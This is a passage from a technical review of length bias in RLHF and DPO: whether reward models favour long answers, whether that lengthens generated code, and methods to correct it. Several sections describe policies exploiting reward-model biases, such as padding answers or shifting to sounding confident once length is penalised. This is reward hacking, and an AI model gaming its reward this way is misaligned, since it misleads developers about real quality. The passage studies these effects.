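This measure differs from excess length because one copy of any duplicated code has to stay, so a program with a verbosity of 0.44 can't simply lose 44% of its lines. Orlanski and colleagues based some of their patterns on verbose code they had seen agents write, which may make the measure better at detecting agents' bad habits than people's.

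Studies of short, self-contained problems have found that generated code is usually shorter than the solutions it is compared with. *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared correct programs from seven models with the reference solutions to HumanEval+, a set of 164 Python problems. The models' programs typically had fewer lines but slightly higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a program. *PROBE* (2026) also found generated code generally shorter than human solutions, though the difference depended on the language. But the models in that study often failed to handle edge cases, so some of their programs may have been shorter because they left out necessary code.

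These results can all be true, because a short puzzle leaves little room for unnecessary code, whereas the programs in *SlopCodeBench* grew over three to eight rounds. Verbosity rose in 75.5% of those runs. Duplication grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%. An agent that copies a block of code and edits the copy, instead of reorganising the program, would produce this result whether or not its training rewarded length.

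### From a preference to a longer program

The causal argument is much better supported for chat than for code.

| Step | Answers in general | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data favour length | Yes, modestly | Mixed results from developers' votes |
| Reward models learn this | Often, though some recent ones penalise length | Some favour explanations and comments; unclear for program length |
| Training raises the score through length | Yes, in small models | No direct test |
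| The added length is in the program | Does not apply | No direct test |

A reward model could learn to favor longer programs even if no rater ever preferred one. The published counts of chosen and rejected answers cover whole responses, mostly from chat. A model could learn from such responses that longer answers are better and apply the same rule to code.

In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, policies earned reward by writing more. When an answer contains code, such a policy can add explanation, comments or executable code. More explanation can't make the program fail, and a comment almost never can, but another branch might. If the reward depends on both correctness and length, the safest way to raise it is to add explanation and comments. This suggests, though only by inference, that length bias would affect the executable lines least.

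Comments can still make a program much longer. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) compared the token counts of code that models wrote in their default style and code they wrote when instructed not to include comments. The counts excluded the surrounding prose and the reasoning.

| Model | Default (tokens) | No comments (tokens) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 603 | 269 | −55% |
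| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 440 | 235 | −47% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 224 | 183 | −18% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 154 | 130 | −16% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 495 | 429 | −13% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 277 | 267 | −4% |

The request had little effect on Qwen3, whose code was still 27% comments. DeepSeek's code shrank by more than half, although comments had made up an average of only 23% of each program. Either a few very long programs consisted mostly of comments, or the model also wrote less code other than comments when it commented less.

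The evidence of bias in reward models is also stronger for comments than for any other part of a program. But the table can't show where the heavy commenting came from. The models differ in size, data and training, and a model could have learned to comment heavily from tutorials without being rewarded for it.

### Code length before and after training

A direct test would give the same tasks to one model before and after preference training and compare the length of the programs that pass. Gee, Gritta and colleagues (2024) came closest in *Code-Optimise*. They trained four code models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Each model wrote 100 solutions to each of 384 training problems from MBPP, a collection of introductory Python tasks. The researchers ran every solution to check whether it passed and how fast it was.

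They then applied DPO to three kinds of preference pairs: passing against failing solutions, quick against slow ones, and both together. For comparison, they also fine-tuned each model on its own working solutions, with no rejected answers. They measured length as the median number of characters in working solutions, using only problems that every version of a model had solved at least once. This is much fairer than comparing all the programs each version wrote.

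DPO consistently shortened the code, by up to 48% on MBPP and up to 23% on HumanEval, the original version of the Python problems that Dou and colleagues used. Fine-tuning on the models' own solutions lengthened the code in every case.

The DPO result shows that preference training doesn't have to lengthen code. Park and colleagues found that DPO doubled the length of chat answers, but the chosen answers in their data were slightly longer than the rejected ones. In Gee and colleagues' data, the slowest solutions tended to be longer, so pairs that favoured speed also tended to favour brevity. DPO apparently followed the length preference in the pairs. That supports one part of the causal argument, since pairs that favoured longer programs might have lengthened the code. It is less clear why choosing passing solutions over failing ones also shortened the code.

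Some of the reduction may come from the models learning when to stop, which would shorten the output without making the central function more concise. The starting models had not been trained as assistants, and such models often continue writing after the solution is complete. When the researchers read dozens of solutions, they found that the DPO models wrote shorter ones partly by leaving out example calls, tests and comments.

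Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, compared base models, trained only to predict text, with their instruct versions, which were also trained to follow requests. They sorted samples of 50 failures by cause. On ClassEval, where the model completes one method of a class, extra or redundant code accounted for 6% of failures in the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 48% in the instruct version. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the share rose from 34% to 98%.

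The instruct versions also failed less often, which could make these shares misleading. Even after accounting for pass rates, failures caused by extra code still rose from about 4% of all tasks for the Qwen base model to 20% for its instruct version, and from about 18% to 41% for DeepSeek. The increase was much smaller on another benchmark, BigCodeBench, where the share of failures with extra code rose from 0% to 6% for Qwen and from 16% to 22% for DeepSeek.

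The two versions differ by everything the developers did in between, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. Chang and colleagues attribute the change to fine-tuning on instructions and responses. They also counted extra code that accompanied a failure, whereas bloated code usually still works. Some instruct models may have been poor at continuing a file, which their later training did not emphasise.

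The models needed for a better test already exist. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models with separate versions after fine-tuning on examples, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. It reports that the seven-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 69.8%, 72.9% and 77.2% on HumanEval+ at those three stages. These pass rates don't measure how long the programs were, and there seems to be no published comparison of the length of passing programs across the stages.

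*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists 13 of the smaller Olmo 3 models, including one trained from the base model by reinforcement learning on code, without fine-tuning or DPO. Comparing that model with the others could help separate the effect of tests on code length from the effect of preferences. However, the developers of the Instruct models promoted concise responses during preference training, so even if those models' code did not get longer, ordinary preference data might still lengthen code.

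### How far can a reward model's bias reach?

A biased reward model can directly lengthen generated code only if developers use it when training on code. Paul and colleagues note that developers mostly avoid reward models when training for code generation and rely on running the programs instead. Zhu and colleagues found that an eight-billion-parameter model averaged 37.0% on four coding benchmarks after training with tests, compared with 29.3% with Skywork's reward model and 33.2% with AceCodeRM. The model reached 38.6% with CodeScaler, Zhu and colleagues' own reward model, so developers may have less reason to avoid reward models in future.

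Tests can't cover every coding request. Someone has to write them, and they require a program that runs on its own, which excludes much of the code in real projects. Model developers may still use preference data for the requests that tests don't cover.

A model that writes code usually also learns from preferences in other subjects. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning combined mathematics, code and instruction-following with general chat, where an AI judge supplied the reward. The Instruct models' DPO data also included pairs that a GPT model had judged. If such training teaches a model to be more thorough in chat, the model may also write more thorough-looking code, but how much of the habit carries over is unknown.

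### Does longer reasoning lead to longer programs?

Sonar's *How Reasoning Impacts LLM Coding Models* (2025) offers evidence on the question Kadam considered unmeasured. Sonar, which sells code analysis software, ran GPT-5 at four levels of reasoning effort on more than 4,400 Java tasks. The pass rates come from 543 of those tasks.

| Reasoning effort | Total lines of code | Lines per task (approx.) | Pass rate |
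|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 490,010 | 111 | 75.4% |
| Low | 561,325 | 128 | 80.5% |
| Medium | 611,112 | 139 | 82.0% |
| High | 727,154 | 165 | 81.8% |

GPT-5 wrote 48% more code at high effort than at minimal effort. The higher pass rate can't plausibly account for the increase. If the pass rate rose by the same amount across all the tasks, about 280 more programs would pass, and each would need more than 800 extra lines to account for all the added code. Between medium and high effort, the code grew by 19% and the pass rate did not improve.

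This is the best available evidence that more reasoning can lengthen the program itself, but it is not conclusive. Sonar changed the effort setting rather than the number of reasoning tokens, and that setting may also affect how thorough the model is. The line counts include programs that failed. Tests also don't show whether the additional lines made a program more secure or easier to maintain, although Sonar's analyser found more problems per passing task at high effort (5.50) than at minimal effort (3.90).

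Long reasoning doesn't always produce long code. In one example from *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026), the model Qwen3-32B wrote 7,430 tokens of reasoning before a correct 12-line program of 103 tokens. One example can't contradict an average over thousands of tasks, but it shows that a method could cut thousands of tokens from a response without shortening the program.

Reasoning can't fully explain long code either. Even with minimal reasoning, GPT-5 wrote more than twice as much code as the older GPT-4o, which wrote about 48 lines per task, so something else about the newer model's training or design must have contributed.

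### What else could make code long?

Even without length bias, generated code could be long because the model imitates long code, because tests don't penalize length, or because the model guards against rare inputs. These explanations differ in their predictions about when code gets longer and what the extra lines contain.

| Explanation | When code should lengthen | What the extra lines should contain |
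|---|---|---|
| Length bias | During training on preferences | Whatever raises the score, such as comments |
| Imitation of verbose code | During fine-tuning on examples | Whatever the examples contain |
| Tests that ignore length | At no particular stage, but existing bloat survives | Anything that doesn't affect the tests |
| Caution about rare inputs | During training on tests, or with more reasoning | Checks and branches |

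Some direct evidence supports **imitation** as a cause of longer code. Gee and colleagues fine-tuned models on working solutions, and the models' code grew most when the examples included the slowest solutions, which tended to be longer. The models had written all the examples themselves, so the training reinforced a habit they already had. Habits from fine-tuning can also survive later training. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked such habits in the Tülu 3 models from fine-tuning through DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Some grew stronger and others weaker, without a clear pattern, but they generally did not disappear.

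Length bias can also spread through imitation. Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples came partly from GPT-4 and other models. If preference training had made one of those models verbose, a new model fine-tuned on its output could copy that style before any preference training of its own. Longer code after fine-tuning would then look like evidence against length bias, even though length bias in the earlier model's training had caused it.

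**Tests that ignore length** explain why bloat persists better than they explain why it appears, because a model gains nothing by shortening a program that already passes. But training on test results can still affect length. Gee and colleagues' models wrote shorter code after learning to prefer passing solutions to failing ones.

The same tests could also lead a model to write longer code by rewarding caution. Suppose a check for an unusual input has a 2% chance of turning a fail into a pass. If passing earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0, adding the check raises the expected reward by 0.02. An unnecessary check doesn't lower the reward unless it breaks the program. A model that maximises this reward should therefore include every check with even a small chance of mattering, although a maintainer might prefer to leave most of them out.

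Sonar's results are consistent with this explanation. Between minimal and high effort, the total cyclomatic complexity of GPT-5's code rose by 41%, almost as much as the number of lines. The longer programs therefore contained many more branches, which comments alone would not have added. The extra branches could be checks for rare inputs, but they could also belong to more elaborate solutions.

If the extra code guards against real cases, removing it should cause failures. When Orlanski and colleagues prompted three GPT models to avoid a list of wasteful patterns, verbosity fell by 28% to 36%. The share of rounds in which the program passed every test stayed at 11.2% for one model, but fell from 10.7% to 9.2% for another and from 14.8% to 9.2% for the third. The largest drop was 11 of 196 rounds. Some of the omitted code may have been useful, or the longer prompt may have distracted the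 models from the task.

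## How can length be taken out of the reward or the objective?

Developers can correct the reward model or change the objective that trains the policy. Most of the methods below shorten answers to general questions, and several also improve the answers' judged quality. But a correction can go too far and penalize long answers that people wanted, and it may push the policy towards a different flaw. These methods act on the length of the whole response, and none of the studies seems to have measured whether generated programs became shorter or kept passing their tests.

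### Subtracting a fixed amount per token

The simplest correction is a length penalty:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − λ · |y|

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and λ is the penalty per token. In the earlier invented example, a reward model added 0.005 points per token, so an answer padded with 200 useless tokens won 73% of comparisons with an equally good answer that lacked them. Setting λ to 0.005 brings that back to 50%, while 0.01 overcorrects and lowers it to 27%.

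Singhal and colleagues tried such a penalty in 2023, and it remains a common baseline. Its weaknesses are that the developer has to guess λ and that it lowers the reward as much for 200 useful tokens as for 200 useless ones.

### Splitting the score in two

Developers can train one part of the reward model to learn the effect of length and then discard that part, which avoids setting a length penalty by hand. Shen and colleagues did this in 2023 with a product of experts, a technique that multiplies the outputs of two models. The main expert had 7 billion parameters, and the one meant to learn length had 560 million. They trained the smaller expert at a higher learning rate and added noise to its input, which obscured the meaning of the words but preserved the answer's length.

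The two experts train together on the same preference pairs. If the small expert accounts for a long answer's win, the main one has little left to learn from that pair. RLHF then uses only the main expert, whose scores were more even across lengths than those of an ordinary reward model. But nothing in this design refers to length, so the small expert could absorb any simple pattern, including a useful one that the main expert would then miss.

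ODIN, a 2024 method by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, adds two output layers, called heads, to one language model. Training pushes the length head's score to correlate with length and the quality head's score to be uncorrelated with it. RLHF then uses only the quality head.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, found that this can go too far. They trained reward models on WebGPT, the human judgements of answers to open questions, and compared four approaches. One balanced the training data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. Their own method adds a third head that reads the prompt and decides how much length should count:

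score = quality score + weight(prompt) × length score

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation of score with length | Errors when people chose the longer answer | Errors when people chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Prompt-dependent | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

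ODIN and balanced data removed nearly all of the correlation with length, but they more than doubled the errors on pairs where people had chosen the longer answer. Some of that increase is expected when a model relies less on length, because a reward model that always picks the longer answer makes no errors on those pairs. The drop of three to four points in overall accuracy is better evidence of overcorrection, though relying on length can also raise an ordinary model's overall accuracy when people choose the longer answer more often.

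The policy trained with the ordinary reward model averaged 261 tokens per answer, up from 198 before RLHF. Balanced data cut the average to 125, well below the starting length, and GPT-4o rated the ordinary policy's answers better by 45% to 25%, with the rest ties. ODIN's policy averaged 206 tokens and roughly tied with the ordinary policy overall, but it lost by 40% to 26% on the prompts where people had chosen the longer answer. The prompt-dependent policy averaged 228 tokens and beat the ordinary one by 37% to 28%. GPT-4o's ratings may favour long answers, but that can't explain this last result, because the ordinary policy's answers were longer.

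The prompt-dependent method learns from raters' choices how much length should count for each kind of question. If raters overvalue length on some kinds of question, the method will learn to give length too much weight there.

### Fitting the curve

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* that their reward model's score rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and sometimes fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token doesn't fit this pattern because it assumes that the bias grows linearly.

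Suppose the bias adds 0.01 points per token up to 100 tokens and nothing after that. A 300-token answer then gains one point from its length, but a penalty of 0.01 per token subtracts three. A penalty set correctly for short answers would therefore subtract too much from long ones.

Zhao and colleagues' method has three stages:

1. They train an ordinary reward model, length bias included.
2. They train a small second model that receives only the length of an answer and learns to predict the reward model's score as closely as possible. Its output traces the curve.
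3. They continue training the reward model on preference pairs, with an added loss equal to the size of the correlation between its scores and the curve. The two models take turns every eight steps, so the curve keeps up as the reward model changes.

The method makes the reward model base its preferences on features of an answer that the answer's length can't predict, rather than subtracting the curve directly.

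Zhao and colleagues compared reward models by having each one relabel 8,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's conversations, then training a policy on those labels with DPO. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with the starting model's, and a statistical adjustment removed the estimated effect of length on its verdicts. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Reward model | Accuracy, longer answer chosen | Accuracy, shorter answer chosen | Answer length after DPO (tokens) | Length-controlled win rate |
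|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 254 | 58.6% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 227 | 57.7% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 244 | 58.9% |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 174 | 62.2% |

The fitted curve shortened answers by almost a third and had the highest win rate. With Gemma2-9B, answers fell from 267 to 189 tokens and the win rate rose by about two points. On Qwen, overall accuracy stayed between 69.8% and 70.5% for every method.

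ODIN therefore did not reduce accuracy here, although it reduced it by more than four points in Bu and colleagues' main test. The difference probably comes from the data, because ODIN also lost little accuracy (0.3 points) when Bu and colleagues tested their reward models on Anthropic's conversations. The same correction may reduce accuracy on some preference datasets but not others.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, sort answers into groups by length and add a loss that grows when scores are distributed differently across the groups. This avoids assuming any particular curve. One version compares all the answers in each group. The other compares chosen answers only with chosen ones and rejected only with rejected ones, so it still allows chosen answers to be longer on average. Policies trained with either version generally did better against the starting model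 than policies trained with a length penalty.

Forcing scores to ignore a feature can still reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues applied the same method to film reviews, where the unwanted feature was a topic such as music or acting. The version that separates chosen from rejected answers lowered accuracy on reviews mentioning the topic from 74% to 58%, while the other version raised it to 88%.

### Changing the prompt or the answer

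The methods so far make a reward model less sensitive to length. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains it to recognise when length matters.

One experiment tested how much ordinary reward models relied on the question by replacing every prompt with the words "empty prompt" and having the models choose between the same answers. Accuracy barely changed. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was 57.9% with the real prompts and 58.2% without them. Across models, about nine in ten preferences stayed the same. The chosen answer in this data was longer 59.8% of the time, so a model could reach similar accuracy by always picking the longer answer. Yet when a prompt set a word limit, the same models did no better than chance at picking the answer that obeyed it.

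Ordinary training compares two answers to one prompt. Cai and colleagues add pairs that compare two prompts for one answer. Suppose the chosen answer has 150 words. They write a second version of the prompt that asks for at most 100 words, and train the reward model to score the answer higher under the original prompt than under the one it violates. For a rejected answer of 80 words, they add a limit that the answer does satisfy, and train the model to score it higher with the limit than without. The loss is:

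−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x + broken limit, y_w)) − λ · log σ(r(x + satisfied limit, y_l) − r(x, y_l))

Here y_w is the chosen answer, y_l is the rejected one, and λ now sets the balance between the two kinds of pair. The answer is identical on both sides of each comparison, so the reward model can't reduce the loss by scoring long answers higher in general. Its score has to depend on whether the length fits the request.

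The reward model needs both pairs with broken length limits and pairs with satisfied ones. When Cai and colleagues trained it only on pairs with broken limits, it learned to give lower scores whenever the prompt contained a limit, even if the answer obeyed it. Training only on pairs with satisfied limits also failed to teach it to follow length instructions.

The evaluation used GPT-4o to rewrite the test answers so that the better one was sometimes longer and sometimes shorter. On this set, the ordinary Llama reward model scored 55.6%, ODIN 60.9% and the new method 72.4%. In RLHF with a seven-billion-parameter reward model, average answer length fell from 597 to 336 with ODIN and to 277 with the new method. The policy's win rate against its starting model rose from 40.3% to 45.0% with ODIN and to 49.3% with the new method. Since even the best win rate was below half, the correction repaired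 much of the damage from RLHF but showed no clear gain over the starting model.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, rewrite the answer rather than the prompt. Suppose the reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. They produce versions of A that keep its content but match B's length, and versions of B that keep its content but match A's length. If the preference reverses in more than half of the length-matched comparisons, they treat the pair as biased and add a new training pair in which B beats the shortened A. They also make versions of an answer that have the same length but worse content, and train the reward model to prefer the original. They report less length bias in the reward model and more concise answers from the policy.

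This approach depends heavily on the rewriting. A classifier checks that the meaning has survived, but if a shortened answer has lost a useful detail, the reversal may be correct. The new training pair also labels B as the better answer, when a reversal shows only that the reward model's preference depended on length.

### Removing a length direction from the activations

A reward model that has already finished training can also be corrected. Before it outputs a score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, h, known as its activations. Fein and colleagues looked for a direction in those numbers that corresponds to verbosity. They took padded and concise correct answers to the same mathematics questions, averaged the activations of each group, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length one, the difference is the direction p. The correction is:

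corrected h = h − (p · h) p

The product p · h measures how far the activations lie along the direction. Subtracting that component removes the direction's effect on the output layer, whether it had rewarded or penalized verbosity.

Several newer reward models penalise verbosity. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, the correction reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07 for an older model that favoured length. For one Skywork model that penalised verbosity, it raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.31. Average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

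Fein and colleagues also used the corrected models for best-of-n selection, with 64 candidate answers per question. The length-controlled win rate improved for four of the five reward models. On school mathematics, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but almost all of the gain came from the oldest and weakest model, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four changed by at most 0.2 points.

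For the open questions, the researchers built a new direction from similar prompts instead of reusing the one from mathematics. A direction found in one subject may therefore not be the best for another, and a developer correcting scores for code would probably need pairs of plain and padded programs.

### Changing the DPO objective

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so the correction has to go into the objective. Park and colleagues, whose experiments showed DPO doubling the length of answers, proposed subtracting α|y| from the reward that the policy is supposed to maximise. The best policy then multiplies each answer's original probability by e^((r − α|y|)/β). Solving for r gives:

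r = β · log-ratio(y) + α|y| + a term that depends only on the prompt

The log-ratio measures how much likelier training has made the answer. The last term is the same for both answers, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula compares them. That leaves a new margin between the chosen and rejected answers:

margin = β · log-ratio(y_w) − β · log-ratio(y_l) + α(|y_w| − |y_l|)

The loss is −log σ(margin), as in ordinary DPO. The plus sign looks wrong at first, because it seems to reward a longer winner. In fact it gives the longer winner a head start, so the policy has less to learn from the pair. The strength of each training update is proportional to σ(−margin), which shrinks as the margin grows. At the start of training both log-ratios are zero, so the length term alone sets the margin. With α at 0.01 (an invented value), the strengths are:

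| Chosen answer | Length term | Strength of the update |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens longer | +1 | 0.27 |
| Same length | 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 tokens shorter | −1 | 0.73 |

A pair with a shorter winner has 2.7 times as much effect on training as one with a longer winner. When the longer answer wins, the objective attributes part of the preference to length and trains the policy only on the rest.

The method doesn't always shorten answers. Cai and colleagues compared it with ordinary DPO and with a DPO version of their own method.

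| Starting model | Ordinary DPO: length, win rate | Length-regularised DPO | Cai and colleagues' version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 517, 33.5% | 583, 40.4% | 208, 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 261, 28.4% | 235, 34.2% | 228, 44.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 436, 46.3% | 466, 49.1% | 202, 58.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 248, 42.5% | 216, 42.6% | 205, 64.3% |

Length-regularised DPO shortened the answers of the two Instruct models but lengthened those of the two base models. A larger α might have prevented this, since Cai and colleagues used the recommended settings rather than tuning α for each model. But tuning it would bring back the problem of choosing the right penalty per token.

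In 2025, Ant Group's Ling team saw a risk that length regularisation would harm performance on complex tasks. This could happen because the objective weakens the training signal from a long preferred answer, even when a hard problem requires that length.

SimPO (simple preference optimization), a 2024 method by Meng, Xia and Chen, changes how the reward is calculated instead of adding a penalty. It divides by the number of tokens and drops the starting model from the formula:

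implicit reward = (β / |y|) · Σ log(policy's probability of the token)

SimPO compares answers by their average log-probability per token, so length alone doesn't change the gap between them. For example, answers of 100 and 400 tokens that both average −0.5 have total log-probabilities of −50 and −200, but SimPO scores them equally. It also requires the chosen answer's average to exceed the rejected answer's by a fixed amount.

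Averaging has side effects. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that without the starting model in the formula, nothing in the objective limits how far the policy can drift from that model. Dividing by length also weakens the training signal for each token in a long answer. Tokens in long rejected answers are therefore pushed down less, much as in GRPO, which could undo part of the correction.

### Does the pressure move to another bias?

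Removing the reward for length may leave other biases in place, and the policy can exploit those instead. *Reward Bias Substitution*, a 2026 paper by some of the researchers who developed the activation method, argues that this is a general risk of correcting one bias at a time.

The argument starts by writing the reward as a sum of features:

reward = g₁ · length + g₂ · confidence + … + the rest

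A correction estimates g₁ on a fixed set of answers and subtracts g₁ · length from the reward. The correction looks successful on those answers because the reward no longer depends on length, but its dependence on confidence is unchanged. When the policy writes new answers, it can therefore still gain reward by sounding certain, though no longer by writing more. The length penalty adds to this incentive because phrases that express doubt take up tokens, and reward models already tend to score them lower.

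What matters is how the trained policy changes, both in real quality and in the biases that the correction didn't target.

| Real quality | Other biases unchanged | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No visible effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The paper proves that no test on a fixed set of answers can always separate success from overcorrection and substitution, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The proof constructs four cases with the same reward model, correction and test answers but different starting policies. Every test score is identical, yet training leads to success in one case, success with a side effect in another, and substitution and overcorrection in the other two. Measuring quality and the other biases in the trained policy's own answers separates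 these outcomes.

The main experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a recent Skywork reward model. The researchers subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens and ran each setting four times.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
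| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

With the strongest penalty, answers were 17% shorter than without a penalty, but accuracy on open questions fell by 15 points. The model also became slightly more confident, and its confidence became a less reliable sign that it was right. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes, so the penalty was responsible.

It is unclear why accuracy fell so much. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, which seems small beside that loss. The researchers did not test whether the policy earned more reward by sounding confident, or whether it refused more questions. The four runs at λ = 8 also varied widely, with a 95% interval for accuracy from 29% to 52%.

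There was also little verbosity to correct, since training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens. The milder penalty brought answers back to about their original length, with a drop in accuracy too small to distinguish from chance. Clear damage appeared only when the penalty pushed answers well below their original length. That damage could be due to overcorrection as much as substitution, and it suggests that the original length is a sensible lower limit.

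*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it from a finished reward model's scores. This correction had looked successful on a fixed set of answers, and *Reward Bias Substitution* tested it on five reward models. With answers to all questions pooled, the average correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same question, the correlation's average size rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and three models went from favoring longer answers to favoring shorter ones.

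This can happen because questions differ. If recipe requests get long answers with high scores and trivia questions get short answers with low scores, length and score rise together across the whole set, even when length makes no difference among the answers to any one question. Subtracting the overall curve then penalizes longer answers within each question. Best-of-n selection and RLHF compare answers to the same question, so the correction has to work within each question.

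The practical effects were mostly small. After the calibration, length-controlled win rates against the uncorrected reward models ranged from 48.2% to 51.2%. The largest loss was on school mathematics, where the accuracy of the answers one reward model selected fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The activation method did better on average, but its win rate for that model on open questions was only 46.2%.

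The paper also reviewed 30 published corrections for biases in preference training. Quality fell in at least one setting for five of them, and no report gave enough detail about the trained policy's other biases to rule out substitution. Researchers have rarely looked for substitution, so the review doesn't show how common it is.

### Have these methods been tested on code?

In the closest test, Bu and colleagues applied their WebGPT reward models to technical questions from StackExchange. The ordinary model agreed with users' votes on 60.7% of pairs. Balanced data lowered that to 54.2% and ODIN to 54.4%, while the prompt-dependent method scored 59.1%. The drop of about six points with balanced data and ODIN was larger than on WebGPT or Anthropic's conversations. Longer technical answers may more often be better, or the ordinary model may have scored higher only because voters favor longer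 answers.

This test scored existing human-written answers that mix code and explanation. It did not train a policy to write programs, so it can't show whether a correction would make programs shorter or cause them to fail.

It is also unclear which part of a response a correction would shorten. Suppose a penalty subtracts 0.02 points per token. If a 100-token explanation adds 3 points to the reward, the penalty subtracts 2, so the policy still gets a higher reward by keeping it. If a 50-token input check adds 0.5 points, the penalty subtracts 1, so the policy gets a higher reward by dropping the check, even if the program needs it. Since some reward models favour explanations and comments more clearly than they favour longer programs, a penalty on the whole response could cut working code before it cuts prose.

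Code has one advantage for these methods, because unit tests could check whether a shortened program still behaves the same way, at least on the inputs the tests cover. Kim and colleagues need a classifier to judge whether a shortened answer still means the same thing.

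## Does controlling length shorten code without breaking it?

Training for brevity can shorten code without making it fail more often. In several experiments, mostly with small models, programs or patches became shorter while pass rates held roughly steady or rose. But a badly designed penalty can give a failing program a higher reward than a correct one, and some models trained only to avoid an analyser's warnings learned to write almost nothing. These experiments reward short code directly instead of removing length bias from a reward model, and they rarely check whether the missing code had a purpose.

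### Learning from the shortest correct program

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* trained models on pairs of correct programs that differ in length. The problems came from APPS, a collection of 10,000 coding problems from contest and practice sites. For 4,500 of them, the researchers pooled human solutions with ten solutions from each of three code models and kept the 120,833 that passed every test. They paired the shortest and longest programs for the same problem, by token count, which gave 3,349 pairs.

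They trained six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters in three ways: fine-tuning on the shorter programs, DPO on the pairs, and fine-tuning followed by DPO. Each model then wrote five solutions to each of 500 new problems. Concise@5 is the share of problems for which at least one of the five passes every test and is shorter than the solution supplied with APPS. It can't exceed Pass@5, the share for which at least one solution passes.

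| Model | Pass@5 before | Concise@5 before | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.4% | 0.4% | 4.0% | 1.4% | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 8.6% | 5.4% | 6.6% | 4.2% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 9.4% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 17.8% | 13.6% | 15.8% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Magicoder 6.7B | 16.0% | 12.0% | 18.2% | 13.0% | 18.6% |
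| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 20.8% | 11.4% | 17.0% | 16.2% | 18.2% |

Fine-tuning produced most of the improvement. Adding DPO improved four of the six models further, by at most 1.2 points, or six problems out of 500. Among programs that passed, the share shorter than the APPS solution rose from 20–67% before training to 93–100% after both stages. With DPO alone, it was 42–65%.

The study does not report Pass@5 for the models trained on conciseness, but their Pass@5 must be at least as high as their Concise@5. After both stages, Magicoder solved at least 18.6% of the problems, up from 16.0%, and Llama at least 3.8%, up from 1.4%. For the other four models, any loss was at most 2.6 percentage points.

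Choosing the shortest solutions may still have held down the pass rate. Training on any correct solutions can raise pass rates, and the shortest ones may be poor examples to learn from. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest Qwen model on solutions chosen for correctness, its Pass@5 reached 27.0%. After fine-tuning on the shortest solutions, its Pass@5 can't have been above about 22%, because the model solved 17.0% of the problems with a short program, and only about 5% of its passing programs were not short, too few to solve many more problems.

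The researchers suggest that DPO may lower the pass rate, though they raise this when discussing a parallel experiment on cyclomatic complexity. DPO only has to widen the gap between the probabilities of the two programs in a pair, so both probabilities can fall. In their example, a model initially gives the chosen program a probability of 30%, the rejected one 20% and a third program 50%. DPO could fully satisfy its objective by changing these probabilities to 20%, 0% and 80%. If the third program is wrong, the model fails more often.

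Fine-tuning avoids this by directly raising the probability of the chosen program. A combined loss starts close to fine-tuning and shifts towards DPO as the model becomes more confident. It beat the two-stage method on Concise@5 for five of the six models, by up to 1.4 points.

None of these scores shows how much shorter the programs became, since a program one token shorter than the APPS solution counts as concise.

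### Shorter code without a length target

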